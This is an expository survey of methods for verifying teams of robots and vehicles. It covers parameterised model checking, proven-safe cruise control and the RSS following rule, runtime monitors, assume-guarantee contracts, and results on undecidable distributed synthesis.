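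The requirements may also refer to what a robot knows. A robot *knows* a fact if the fact is true in every reachable state that looks the same to that robot as the current one. In the main example, each robot drives along its own track with a sensor that may be off by one position, and halts when the sensor reads 3 or more. The requirement is that whenever a robot halts, it knows that every other robot is in the target zone, positions 2 to 4. This involves only two robots at a time, the one that halts and one other, so Kouvaros and Lomuscio checked a team of two, which proved the requirement for every larger team. That check covered 201 states and took under a tenth of a second. Checking larger teams directly took 18 seconds for 30 robots and 868 seconds for 60, and had not finished after an hour for 90.

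The speed comes from strict limits on interaction. Two robots can't make an arrangement between themselves while the others do something else, and no robot can block another's own move. The two robots in the warehouse corridor therefore fall outside the class, as would a better charging rule that lets a robot enter only if a charger is free. Requirements also may not use the operator "next", because they could use it to count the robots in a team, which would make the problem undecidable again.

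In *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* (2016), Kouvaros and Lomuscio gave cutoff procedures for three wider classes, in which robots also interact with a shared environment. The better charging rule fits this setting if the room has a controller that admits one robot at a time. Robots still can't interact directly in pairs. *Regular Model Checking Approach to Knowledge Reasoning over Parameterized Systems (technical report)* (2021) points out that most cutoff methods need special tuning for each class of system. A change to how the robots communicate may therefore require a new theorem as well as a new check.

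Later work allows for teams that change or contain faulty robots. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) covers teams that robots can join and leave during a run. *Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2017) calculates what ratio of faulty to working robots a swarm can tolerate, whatever its size, and applies this to the alpha algorithm, a rule for gathering a swarm.

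*Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2020) adds random faults and studies a foraging swarm of unlimited size. A fault can, for example, flip a yes-or-no variable in a robot's memory or raise a number by one. The engineer specifies how likely each fault is, then checks a requirement such as "after any fault, the swarm still recovers with high probability". The model allows at most one fault per robot at each step, and the environment never fails. The problem is undecidable in general, so the paper's procedure doesn't settle every case.

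### A proof for any number of cars

A *deductive* proof can cover continuous motion and physical interaction as well as any number of robots. It derives the property from the equations of motion by logical rules, and a computer can check each step. However, a person usually has to find the right invariant.

Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011), in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, proved that cars on a highway never collide, for any number of cars and lanes. They started with two cars in one lane. A car can accelerate at up to A, and its hardest braking is somewhere between b and B, where b is what every car can manage and B is the most that any car can. The follower, at position x_f and speed v_f, is safely behind the leader, at x_l and v_l, if it is behind and

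x_f + v_f²/(2b) < x_l + v_l²/(2B)

The left side is where the follower stops with the weakest brakes the model allows, and the right side is where the leader stops with the strongest. For two cars at 30 meters per second, with b = 6 and B = 8 meters per second squared, the gap must exceed 18.75 meters.

The follower may take up to ε seconds to react, and it might be accelerating during that time. It may therefore choose freely between braking and accelerating only if the inequality still holds after adding

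(A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f)

to the left side. Otherwise it must brake, or stay where it is if it has already stopped. With A = 2 and a reaction time of half a second, the required gap rises to about 39 meters. Loos and colleagues proved with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions, that two cars following this rule never collide.

To cover a whole lane, they replaced the variables for two cars with functions, so that x(i) is the position of car i, and proved the property for an arbitrary i. The logic they used allows statements about all cars at once. *A Complete Axiomatization of Quantified Differential Dynamic Logic for Distributed Hybrid Systems* (2012) explains that this is needed because a street has no prior limit on the number of cars, and there is no guarantee that checking every arrangement of, say, four cars is enough.

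If every car keeps the invariant with the car directly in front, each car is safely behind all the cars ahead of it. The invariant puts a car's latest stopping point short of the earliest stopping point of the car in front. That car's earliest stopping point can't be beyond its own latest one, which is short of the earliest stopping point of the next car, and so on up the lane. Reaction delays therefore don't add up from car to car.

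This rule also avoids the trap in which robot A had to brake for B and speed up for C. Only the follower is responsible for the gap, so a car never has to speed up for the one behind it, and braking is always allowed. This division of responsibility depends on all the cars driving in the same direction, so it wouldn't work for two robots meeting head-on.

Cars can also enter and leave. The model records whether each car exists in a given lane, and a car may appear in a lane only if it is safely behind the car in front and safely ahead of the car behind. During a lane change, the car exists in both lanes. The proof therefore covers several cars changing lanes at once, which can otherwise endanger a car between them by requiring it to speed up and slow down at the same time.

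The guarantee assumes that every car receives accurate information within ε seconds and can identify the car directly ahead. It also assumes that every car can brake at b or more, and none can brake harder than B. A chosen acceleration takes effect immediately, the road is straight, and cars have no length, although one could add a length to the formula. Loos and colleagues left inaccurate sensors, curved lanes and sensors that update at different times for later work. They also didn't prove that traffic keeps moving, and the rule permits every car to stop and stay stopped.

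The reaction time is partly a design choice when cars learn about each other by radio. In *Efficiency analysis of formally verified adaptive cruise controllers* (2013), Loos, Witmer and colleagues studied how much time a controller should allow for an update. Allowing more time makes the update more likely to arrive but lowers the acceleration that is safe in the meantime. In the example above, raising ε from half a second to one second increases the required gap from 39 to 60 meters.

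### Teams controlled by neural networks

The cruise control has a short rule that a person can reason about. A neural network's behavior depends on thousands or millions of learned numbers. Exact verification is still possible for networks built from *rectified linear units*, which output a number z if it is positive and zero otherwise. For each unit, the verifier introduces a binary variable δ and requires the output y to satisfy

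y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ Mδ, y ≤ z + M(1 − δ)

where M is again a very large number. If δ is 1, these conditions force y to equal z, and if δ is 0, they force y to be zero. A mixed-integer solver can then look for a starting state from which the network's commands lead to a collision. If it proves that none exists, the guarantee covers every starting state in the range.

The difficulty is scale, because a robot with 50 such units needs 50 binary variables for one decision, and ten robots making 20 decisions each need 10,000. In the worst case, each added variable doubles the work. The number of decisions also has to be fixed in advance. The problem is undecidable if that number is unlimited, even for one robot, because a network of this kind can simulate any computer program if it keeps acting on its own results.

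*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) addresses the two problems together. It studies teams of any size, with the number of agents as a parameter of the model, whose agents combine neural networks with explicit rules. The copying argument suggests why this could work, since it depends on the robots being identical and interacting in limited ways, whatever controls them. But a cutoff only reduces the number of robots to check. Each remaining robot still has its own network, which may be too large for exact methods. Checking a learned certificate on samples takes less computation but gives weaker evidence.

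### Monitoring by the robots themselves

All these methods examine a model before the robots run. A *runtime monitor* observes what the robots do and reports whether their behavior meets the requirement. It covers only the runs it observes, but it doesn't depend on a model of the brakes or the floor, so it can detect failures the model left out.

In a decentralized team, the information a monitor needs is spread across the robots. To check that the door is open whenever B is in the doorway, the monitor has to combine A's observation of the door with B's reading of its own position. If each of 100 robots sends its observations to every other robot, the team sends 9,900 messages per step. Sending everything to one robot takes only 99, but the verdict then depends on that robot and has to wait for the slowest link. Robots could also report only changes, but then a lost message would look the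 same as no change.

Some of the delay comes from the requirement itself. If a drone must keep its distance for the next two minutes, a monitor can report a violation at once but can't confirm success until the two minutes are over. When a requirement nests one time interval inside another, the waits add up.

*STL-GO* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors for the graph-based logic that Paul and colleagues later used for planning. Each agent's monitor uses recorded data from that agent and whatever the agent has learned about others by sensing or communication. It returns "satisfied", "violated" or "unknown". Suppose B has three neighbors and needs at least two that are not charging. The requirement is satisfied if B knows that two are not charging, and violated if it knows that two are charging. If B knows about only one of them, the verdict is unknown.

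The same logic determines how to combine verdicts. When a team requirement applies to every robot, one "violated" verdict makes the team's verdict "violated", and one "unknown" is enough to rule out "satisfied". Zhao and colleagues show that definite verdicts are always correct, assuming that every agent knows all the graphs (who can sense or reach whom), even if it doesn't know the other agents' states.

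In simulations of 500 drones by Zhao and colleagues, a monitor with complete information took 0.17 milliseconds on average to check whether one drone kept its distance from the others. Checking all the drones took 86 milliseconds, so computing time was not a serious obstacle.

Missing information was a bigger problem in a test on real data from Jersey City's bike-sharing system. Zhao and colleagues treated its 118 stations as agents and checked two requirements for a busy station on each day of October 2024. One required that, if the station had fewer than five bikes, at least five routes of eight minutes or less lead to stations with at least eight bikes. Walking and public transportation counted as separate routes, so five routes could lead to as few as three stations. A monitor with complete information found that the requirement held on all 31 days. The station's own monitor confirmed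 this for 30 days and returned "unknown" for the other.

The second requirement was meant to keep bikes from piling up in one area. Whenever more than 15 bikes arrived at the station in an hour, it allowed at most four stations within 2 miles to have a net gain of more than five bikes. With complete information, the monitor found that the requirement held on 12 days and failed on 19. The station's own monitor confirmed the 12 days when it held but returned "unknown" for all 19 failures. To report a violation, it would have needed data showing such gains at five or more nearby stations. An operator who responded only to definite violations would have missed all 19. Operators therefore need a response to "unknown" verdicts too, such as requesting the missing data.

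## When guarantees for single agents add up to one for the team

A monitor on one robot often lacks the data to judge the whole team, and a model checker that covers the whole team soon has too many states to search. Engineers can avoid both problems by proving properties of each robot separately and then combining the results. This requires them to state exactly what each proof may assume about the other robots.

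### Assumptions and promises

A *contract* states what a component guarantees if its surroundings behave as assumed. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) developed a general theory of contracts, with operations for combining them. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues later brought the scattered results on contracts into one mathematical framework in *Contracts for System Design*.

In the warehouse door example, suppose A promises to stay at the control panel for 20 seconds after announcing that the door is open. B assumes that the door stays open for those 20 seconds and that nobody is standing in the doorway. B promises to enter only in the first 10 seconds and to be through before the 20 seconds are up. A's promise satisfies B's assumption about the door. Neither robot can promise that people will keep out of the doorway, so the team as a whole must still assume it.

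In general, suppose robot 1 promises M₁ under assumption E₁, and robot 2 promises M₂ under assumption E₂. Together they promise both M₁ and M₂ under an assumption E if two conditions hold:

- E and M₂ together imply E₁.
- E and M₁ together imply E₂.

An engineer who verifies B needs only A's contract, not A's controller. Engineers can also replace a component without endangering the rest, as long as the new one satisfies the same contract, as Saoud, Girard and Fribourg (2021) point out in *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems*. However, someone has to find suitable contracts first, and software for this is fairly new. Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2024) present a tool that computes with contracts in *Pacti*, and note that practical algorithms had advanced less than the theory.

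### When each promise relies on the other

At the door, B relies on A but A doesn't rely on B. Suppose instead that A and B drive toward each other in a two-lane aisle, and each may leave its lane only to dodge the other. Each is then guaranteed to stay in its lane provided that the other does. The rule above implies that both will stay in their lanes with no further assumption, but the reasoning is circular. *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) showed that such circular reasoning is valid only in some cases.

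Each robot can promise to stay in its lane on the assumption that the other does. This circular reasoning is valid if each promise has to hold for at least one step longer than its assumption. Both robots start in their lanes. If both have stayed there through step *n*, both assumptions have held so far, so both promises must hold at step *n* + 1. By induction, neither robot ever leaves its lane.

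The phrase "one step longer" closes a loophole. In 1993, Abadi and Lamport wrote a contract as "E implies M", where E is the assumption and M is the promise. Under that form, A could swerve first, cause B to swerve, and still satisfy its own contract because B had left its lane. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) therefore adopted the stronger form, under which a promise may fail only after its assumption has failed.

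The induction doesn't work for liveness. Suppose robots A and B stand at a doorway, and each one's contract requires it to move eventually if the other does. If both stand still forever, neither assumption is met, so neither robot has broken its contract. Yet the circular argument would conclude that both move. Induction fails here because there is no first step at which a contract is broken, since a robot that hasn't moved yet might still move later. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission".

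Their theorem therefore requires the assumptions to be safety properties. The promises may include liveness properties, so A can promise to eventually reach the packing station as long as B never enters A's lane. They also prove that, under a mild condition, engineers can rewrite a contract so that its assumption is a safety property.

Deadlines are another solution, because "B moves within 10 seconds" is a safety property. If each robot promises to move within 10 seconds and assumes the other will too, neither assumption can fail before the 10 seconds are up. Each robot must keep its promise for longer than its assumption holds, so it must move in time whether or not the other has. A controller that waits for the other robot violates its own contract, and an engineer can find this by checking that robot alone. At a narrow doorway the robots can't both go at once, so the designer has to give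 them different contracts. For example, A could promise to go through within 10 seconds, and B could promise to follow within 10 seconds of A clearing the doorway.

Other rules, including Tsay's in linear temporal logic, do allow liveness assumptions. Abadi and Lamport describe earlier rules that require either an explicit induction or extra assertions to break the circle. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* found that several established rules, though valid, cannot prove certain true statements about pairs of components, typically ones about liveness. A team may therefore be correct even when a proof by contracts fails. Lamport became skeptical of splitting proofs up, and gave a later paper on composition the subtitle "A Way to Make Proofs Harder". The strongest reason to split a proof is that the pieces may be small enough for a computer to check when the whole is not, a possibility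 Abadi and Lamport noted in 1995.

### Contracts for continuous motion

Continuous time has no next step, so "one step longer" needs a substitute. Saoud and colleagues define two ways to satisfy a contract. A robot satisfies it *weakly* if its promise holds up to time *t* whenever its assumption has held up to *t*. It satisfies the contract *strongly* if the promise then also holds for some further time δ > 0. Weak satisfaction is enough when the influence between robots forms no loops, as at the door. When there are loops, their general theorem requires at least one robot in each loop to satisfy its contract strongly.

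Saoud and colleagues show why with a single system that reacts to its own output, and their example adapts easily to two robots. Suppose each robot measures how many meters the other has moved from its starting point and drives at a speed, in meters per second, equal to the square root of that number. If B never moves, neither does A, so A weakly satisfies the contract "stay put as long as B stays put". The same goes for B. But the equations also have a solution in which both robots have moved t²/4 meters after *t* seconds. Each then drives at t/2 meters per second, the square root of t²/4. After two seconds, both are a meter from where they started. Neither robot moved first, because both promises and both assumptions failed at the same instant.

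A delay fixes this. If A reacts to where B was a tenth of a second ago, A's guarantee holds for a tenth of a second longer than its assumption. Real controllers already have such delays because they sample their sensors at intervals. However, the robots need more room when they react more slowly.

A safety margin also works. In the two-lane aisle, suppose an engineer proves that A stays in its lane even if B strays up to 10 centimeters over the line. If B can't move sideways faster than 2 meters per second, it needs at least 0.05 seconds to use up the margin, so A's guarantee holds for at least that long after B crosses the line. The drawback is that A must keep clear of a 10-centimeter strip that B should never enter. *Sufficient Conditions for Robust Safety in Differential Inclusions Using Barrier Functions* (2022) connects this to barrier functions: under mild conditions, a system that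 stays safe under small perturbations satisfies its contract strongly.

Sometimes neither is necessary. Saoud and colleagues prove that weak satisfaction is enough, even in loops, if the robots' motion changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in what they observe. The square root violates this condition because it is infinitely steep at zero, so a tiny movement by one robot can cause a disproportionate response from the other. The proof covers only contracts about staying within fixed limits, and it excludes controllers whose commands can jump, such as Lindemann and Dimarogonas's controller for shared deadlines.

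### Contracts with deadlines

Robots that move continuously can also guarantee that they will meet deadlines, such as reaching the dock within 60 seconds. In *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Liu, Saoud and colleagues (2022) enclose each robot's robustness value, which measures how well the robot satisfies its STL condition, in a *funnel* whose lower edge rises over time. In one of their examples, the value must become positive within the first 8 seconds. The lower edge reaches 0.1 by about the sixth second and never drops below it afterward, so a robot that stays inside the funnel must complete the task. Each robot guarantees that it will stay inside its own funnel, assuming that its neighbors stay inside theirs.

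Because the funnel doesn't include its edges, a promise might outlast its assumption by half a second, then by a quarter, then by an eighth, and these extensions would never add up to more than one second. Liu and colleagues therefore require the promise to outlast its assumption by the same time δ at every step. If δ is a tenth of a second, 600 extensions cover a minute. They prove that if every robot starts inside its funnel and satisfies its contract in this sense, the whole team completes its tasks.

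They also give a controller that each robot can run on its own, with commands that grow stronger as the robot nears an edge of the funnel. Like Lindemann and Dimarogonas's controller, it puts no limit on the commands and needs a robot that can push its state in every direction. The funnel is also stricter than the task requires, because the robot has to make progress throughout. A robot that waited for 50 seconds and then dashed to the dock could meet the deadline but would violate the contract.

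In that work, each robot has its own task, and the others affect it only physically. *Controller Synthesis of Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic Tasks for Multi-Agent Systems* (Liu, Saoud and Dimarogonas, 2023) extends the method to tasks that several robots share. Robots in the same group give guarantees about the group's joint motion and make assumptions only about neighbors outside the group. Lindemann and Dimarogonas had treated all such outside influence as an unknown disturbance below a fixed bound that every robot always had to allow for. With contracts, the bound comes from the neighbors' guarantees, and it can tighten as their funnels narrow.

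### When mutual influence dies out

Suppose robots A and B carry a long shelf together. If A drifts off its path, it drags B along, and B then pulls on A. *Small-gain* conditions ensure that such effects die out instead of growing.

Let β be the farthest that either robot strays when its partner stays exactly on its path. Suppose that a partner's deviation adds at most γ times its own size, where γ is the *gain*. If γ is less than 1 and the robots start close enough to their paths, neither ever strays farther than

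β / (1 − γ)

With β = 5 centimeters and a gain of γ = 0.5, each round's effects are half those of the last, so the limit is 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 centimeters. With a gain of 0.9, the limit is 50 centimeters. With a gain of 1 or more, the theorem gives no limit, although the robots may still behave well in practice.

Saoud and colleagues derive this result from contracts. Each robot's contract assumes that its partner stays within a distance *a* and guarantees that the robot itself stays within γa + β. If *a* is slightly larger than β/(1 − γ), the guarantee is slightly stricter than the partner's assumption, which gives the margin that a loop needs. To lower the gain, a designer must make each robot respond less to the other, for example with a softer grip on the shelf. The designer must also keep the whole width β/(1 − γ) clear of obstacles.

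Keeping gains small also matters when there is no loop. When robots drive in a line and each reacts only to the one ahead, their contracts combine easily. But if each robot amplifies the deviation of the one ahead by 10 percent, a 5-centimeter wobble by the leader can grow to about 34 centimeters at the twentieth follower.

### Constraints that robots can meet only one at a time

Contracts can also fit together logically and still require incompatible actions. In the section on barrier functions, the robot caught between two others had to brake for one and speed up for the other. Aircraft have a similar problem but can't fall back on stopping.

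*Composition of Safety Constraints For Fixed-Wing Collision Avoidance Amidst Limited Communications* (Squires, Pierpaoli and colleagues, 2019) studies small fixed-wing aircraft, which have a minimum speed and a limited turning rate. Its barrier function is based on a chosen evading maneuver, such as a steady left turn. The function equals the smallest separation two aircraft would reach if both flew the maneuver forever, minus the required separation. The squared distance between the aircraft wouldn't work as a barrier function, because by the time it is small, they may be unable to turn away. While the barrier function is at least zero, the maneuver is always a safe command, so the filter has at least one solution. The filter can also choose any other command that meets the condition.

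This works for two aircraft but can fail for three. In their example, the barrier function for aircraft 1 and 2 assumes that both turn right, and the one for aircraft 1 and 3 assumes that both turn left. Speeds range from 1 to 2 and turning rates from −1 to 1, with positive values for left turns. When both functions are at zero, they require

v₁ + v₂ + ω₁ + ω₂ ≤ 0 and ω₁ + ω₃ ≥ v₁ + v₃

where v is speed and ω is turning rate. Even at minimum speed, the first condition requires aircraft 1 and 2 to turn right as sharply as they can, and the second requires aircraft 1 and 3 to turn left as sharply as they can. Aircraft 1 can satisfy either condition but not both. Each pair's guarantee silently assumed that aircraft 1 was free to do what that pair needed.

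The remedy is to assign each aircraft one maneuver and use it in the barrier functions for all its pairs. The maneuvers can differ, so aircraft 1 could turn left while aircraft 2 flies straight and aircraft 3 turns right. If every aircraft flies its assigned maneuver, they satisfy all the conditions at once, so a common solution exists for any number of aircraft. Squires and colleagues also split the conditions so that the aircraft don't have to send each other their commands, although each must still know the position and heading of all the others.

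In exchange, the team has to treat more situations as unsafe. If the assigned maneuver is a left turn, an encounter that two aircraft could escape only by turning right is outside the safe set. Squires and colleagues simulated 20 aircraft flying across a circle with a radius of 200 meters, and all of them kept the required separation of 5 meters. When the maneuver was to fly straight at slightly different speeds, however, the aircraft had to start out pointing 25 degrees away from the center to begin in the safe set, compared with 2 degrees when there were only two aircraft.

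### A following-distance contract for cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of contracts for road traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). It contains rules for following, changing lanes, yielding and driving where visibility is poor. The following rule requires a gap of at least

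v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and *a* is the most it may accelerate during that time. The rear car promises to brake at *b* or more once it responds, and it assumes that the front car never brakes harder than B.

Suppose both cars are driving at 20 meters per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and an acceleration of at most 2 meters per second squared. The rear car brakes at 4 meters per second squared or more, and the front car at 8 or less.

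| Stage | Distance |
|---|---|
| Rear car travels during its response time | 10.25 m |
| Rear car brakes from 21 m/s to a stop | 55.1 m |
| Front car brakes from 20 m/s to a stop | 25.0 m |
| Required gap: 10.25 + 55.1 − 25.0 | 40.4 m |

The RSS formula is algebraically equivalent to the one that Loos and colleagues proved safe for cruise control, and the rear car must likewise brake once the gap shrinks to the limit. RSS also adds rules for other situations and defines who is responsible for a crash.

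Within a lane, the contracts aren't circular, because no car relies on the one behind it. But each car does rely on the car ahead keeping its contract. If the front car hits a stationary truck, it stops in almost no distance, and the rear car would have needed a gap of 65.4 meters to avoid hitting it.

A common criticism is that the guarantee depends on numbers nobody knows exactly. In the example, a gap of 15.4 meters would be enough if both cars were certain to brake at 4 meters per second squared. The other 25 of the 40.4 meters are needed only because nobody knows how hard each car will brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want society to agree on reasonable values, since a car that prepared for every conceivable event could hardly drive at all. IEEE standard 2846, published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions that such safety models should make about other road users but doesn't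 fix the values.

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out that slopes, curves and slippery surfaces change how well cars brake, sometimes in the middle of a maneuver. If a wet road halves both braking rates in the example, the required gap grows to 70.5 meters. They also found that the formula needs an extra case for collisions that occur while both cars are still moving. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 meters per second squared and the front car at only 4. The formula then gives a required gap of zero, because the rear car stops in a much shorter distance. But the rear car needs time to respond after the front car starts to brake, and the gap shrinks by almost 1.9 meters before the rear car has slowed to the front car's speed. To avoid using worst-case values everywhere, they propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow categories,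 each with its own limits. The car then has to identify its current category correctly.

Critics also object that RSS is designed only to keep a car from causing crashes, which is a weaker goal than keeping it out of crashes altogether. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that it's impossible to guarantee a car will never be in a crash. A car with others on all sides can't escape if one of them swerves into it. RSS does require a car to avoid a crash that someone else is causing, if it can do so without causing another.

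The cars also have to measure distances and speeds correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue separately, on statistical grounds, that several sensing systems are unlikely to make the same dangerous mistake at once. This requires the systems' errors to be nearly independent, which is doubtful if, for example, heavy rain affects all the systems. The rule for following another car can be proved once and for all, but the evidence that a car measures accurately enough to apply it has to come from testing.

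## What agents that see only part of the situation can guarantee

A robot can keep a promise only if it can observe whatever the promise depends on. Suppose A and B stand at opposite ends of a passage that is wide enough for one robot. Each knows whether its own load is urgent, but not whether the other's is. They can't communicate, and each decides once, at the same moment, whether to enter or wait. There are two requirements:

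- The robots never both enter.
- A robot with an urgent load enters if the other robot's load is not urgent.

No pair of rules meets both requirements. If A's load is urgent and B's isn't, A has to enter. A can't tell this case from the one where both loads are urgent, so it has to enter whenever its own load is urgent. The same goes for B, so when both loads are urgent, both robots enter and collide. Random choices don't help, because each robot would still have to enter with probability 1 whenever its load was urgent.

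A computer that knew about both loads could solve the problem, and so could the robots if A could send B one reliable message. A would enter exactly when its load is urgent, and B would enter exactly when its own load is urgent and A's is not. A timetable would also prevent collisions, for example by letting A use the passage only in the first half of each minute and B only in the second half. But this changes the task, because an urgent load may then have to wait in front of an empty passage.

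### When messages can get lost

If the radio can lose any message, it can lose all of them. Each robot then knows only about its own load, and the proof above applies again. So no exchange of messages, however long, can guarantee both requirements.

The robots can still guarantee the first one if B waits unless it has heard that A's load is not urgent. A lost message may keep B waiting needlessly, but it can't cause a collision, and A doesn't need to know whether its message arrived.

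Acting together is harder. Suppose A and B must lift a shelf from both ends, and it falls if only one of them lifts. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyzes an older version of this task, the *coordinated attack problem*. Two generals on separate hills can defeat an enemy only if they attack at the same time, and the messenger between them may be captured. General A proposes an attack at dawn but won't attack without knowing that General B got the message. General B therefore sends an acknowledgment, but then needs to know that it arrived, and so on.

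No number of acknowledgments is enough. Suppose the generals could attack after some number of delivered messages, and take the smallest such number. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals always attack together, the other one must attack even if it didn't arrive. One fewer message would therefore have been enough, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number. That leaves only an attack with no messages delivered, and the generals had no plan to attack without one.

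Halpern and Moses explain this result in terms of *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. They prove that whenever the generals attack, the attack must be common knowledge. But each delivered message adds at most one level of "everyone knows". They also prove that if delivery isn't guaranteed, messages can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have become so without them. The generals therefore never attack, even if every message arrives.

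A shared clock is one solution, because at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. Robots programmed in advance to lift at five can do so together. But if A's gripper fails a minute before five, A has no certain way to call off the lift.

Another option is to accept a small difference in timing. Halpern and Moses describe weaker forms of common knowledge that many real systems can attain, and that are enough for agents to act within a fixed time of each other. If every message arrives within 50 milliseconds, A can start lifting when it sends the signal and B when it receives it. If both lift at 10 centimeters per second, the ends of the shelf never differ in height by more than 5 millimeters.

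If messages can get lost, repeating them reduces the risk. Suppose the radio loses each copy with probability 0.1, independently of the others. If A sends six copies before lifting, the chance that B receives none is one in a million. B is still not guaranteed to receive the message, and the losses won't be independent if a metal shelf is blocking the signal.

### Why no algorithm can always find the controllers

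In the passage, each robot has only four possible rules, so an engineer could check all 16 pairs. Most controllers also use memory, so an engineer might have to consider an unlimited number of them. The planners in the section on temporal logic could assume a central computer that knows the whole state. In *distributed synthesis*, an algorithm must find a separate controller for each robot. Each controller can use only what its own robot observes, and the team must satisfy a formula whatever its surroundings do.

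Pnueli and Rosner (1990), in *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every arrangement of robots and every formula, whether suitable controllers exist. The problem is undecidable even for two robots with separate inputs and no communication, and even when the formulas are in linear temporal logic.

*Uniform Distributed Synthesis* (Finkbeiner and Schewe, 2005) gives a later proof that no algorithm can always decide whether suitable controllers exist. It turns any computer program into a formula that two robots must satisfy. Each robot has a start button that the other can't observe, and once someone presses it, the robot must print the successive states of the program's run. The formula fixes the first two states. It also requires that if one robot prints a state while the other prints the state after it, the next two states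 they print must be related in the same way. Neither robot knows how far the other has got, so each can be sure of meeting this requirement only by printing the true run. The formula also requires both robots to report eventually that the program has halted. Controllers with finite memory can therefore satisfy the formula exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

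Finkbeiner and Schewe also identified which arrangements cause the problem. An *information fork* exists when two robots whose controllers are not yet fixed receive information from their surroundings, directly or through others, and neither can fully deduce what the other has received. Distributed synthesis is decidable exactly when the arrangement has no information fork, and a computer can check for forks quickly. The passage has a fork because neither robot knows about the other's load. Giving B everything that A observes would remove it.

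When links are unreliable, even unlimited messages may not be enough. *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies two processes that send each other everything they know in every round, where at least one of the two messages always arrives. It gives a computer-checked proof that the synthesis problem is still undecidable.

The difficulty here comes from uncertainty about which messages arrived. In each round, only A's message arrives, only B's does, or both do, so after ten rounds there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible histories. These form a chain in which any two neighboring histories look the same to one of the robots, so that robot must act the same way in both. A formula can therefore link the robots' actions along the whole chain. Because the chain grows with every round, these actions can encode the unlimited counters of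 a simple computer.

Bollig and colleagues compare this with earlier work in which both processes immediately learn which messages arrived. In that setting, the problem is decidable if there is a limit on the number of consecutive rounds without a delivery. When the processes lack that knowledge, the problem is decidable, for a broad class of rules about which messages can get lost, if and only if the processes can repeatedly agree on a value within a bounded number of rounds. They can do this if, for example, the link from process A to process B never fails, because B can always adopt A's value.

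### The cost of planning a fixed number of steps

The standard model for teams of agents that each see only part of the situation is the *decentralized partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. It specifies how likely each joint action is to lead to each new state, what each agent is likely to observe there, and what reward the team receives. An agent's policy assigns an action to every sequence of observations it might have made. If a mission has a fixed number of steps, there are only finitely many policies, so an algorithm could in principle try them all.

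Suppose each observation and each action has two possible values. Over five steps, an agent can receive 62 different observation sequences, so it has 2⁶², or about 4.6 × 10¹⁸, possible policies. Two such agents have about 2 × 10³⁷ pairs of policies.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, studied how hard it is to decide whether some joint policy earns at least a given expected reward in a mission with fewer steps than the model has states. For two or more agents, the problem is NEXP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Provably, no algorithm solves it in polynomial time, and any algorithm will probably take doubly exponential time in the worst case. With three or more agents, this holds even if their combined observations always reveal the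 whole state.

Their proof also relies on testing the agents separately. For example, a floor might have 1,024 by 1,024 squares, with rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. The environment picks two squares at random and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit, over 40 steps. Each agent then names a tile for its square, and the team loses a point if the two answers could not belong to the same legal floor. The agents can guarantee that they lose no points only if their policies contain the same legal tiling of more than a million squares. Yet the problem is short to write down, because 20 bits are enough to identify a square.

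A single agent with partial information avoids some of this difficulty by replacing its history with a *belief*, a probability for each possible state. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), decentralized problems are harder because the agents have no common belief. A's best action depends on what B will do, which depends on observations that A hasn't seen. If the mission has no time limit, it is undecidable whether a good enough policy exists. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) notes that finding an approximate solution is also hard.

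### What the limits leave possible

Undecidability rules out an algorithm that works for every problem of a given type, and NEXP-completeness concerns the worst cases. Neither prevents an engineer from verifying a particular team. Once someone has written controllers for A and B, the robots and their surroundings form a single system. If that system has finitely many states, a model checker can in principle examine them all, including the parts that the robots can't observe. But no controllers can do what the passage and the coordinated attack require, so for those the engineer has to change the task or improve the communication.

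Synthesis also remains possible when robots can be ordered by what they know, so that of any two, one knows everything the other knows. For example, in a line of robots where only the first receives outside information and each passes messages to the next, the first can predict what all the others will do. Finkbeiner and Schewe's algorithm handles every such arrangement, but each additional level of knowledge can add another exponential to its running time. *Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies* (2015) proves that synthesis is still decidable for a class of games in which the order changes during play. *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps* (2014) points out that even when two robots each know something the other doesn't, that information may not matter to the task, and it gives a condition for decidability that doesn't require any ordering.

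Engineers can also remove a fork by fixing the programs of some controllers in advance. In one of Finkbeiner and Schewe's examples, five processes pass messages both ways around a ring. Synthesis is undecidable for this ring but becomes decidable once an engineer fixes the program of one particular process. Finkbeiner and Schewe expect this to help with maintenance, when engineers usually change only a few components.

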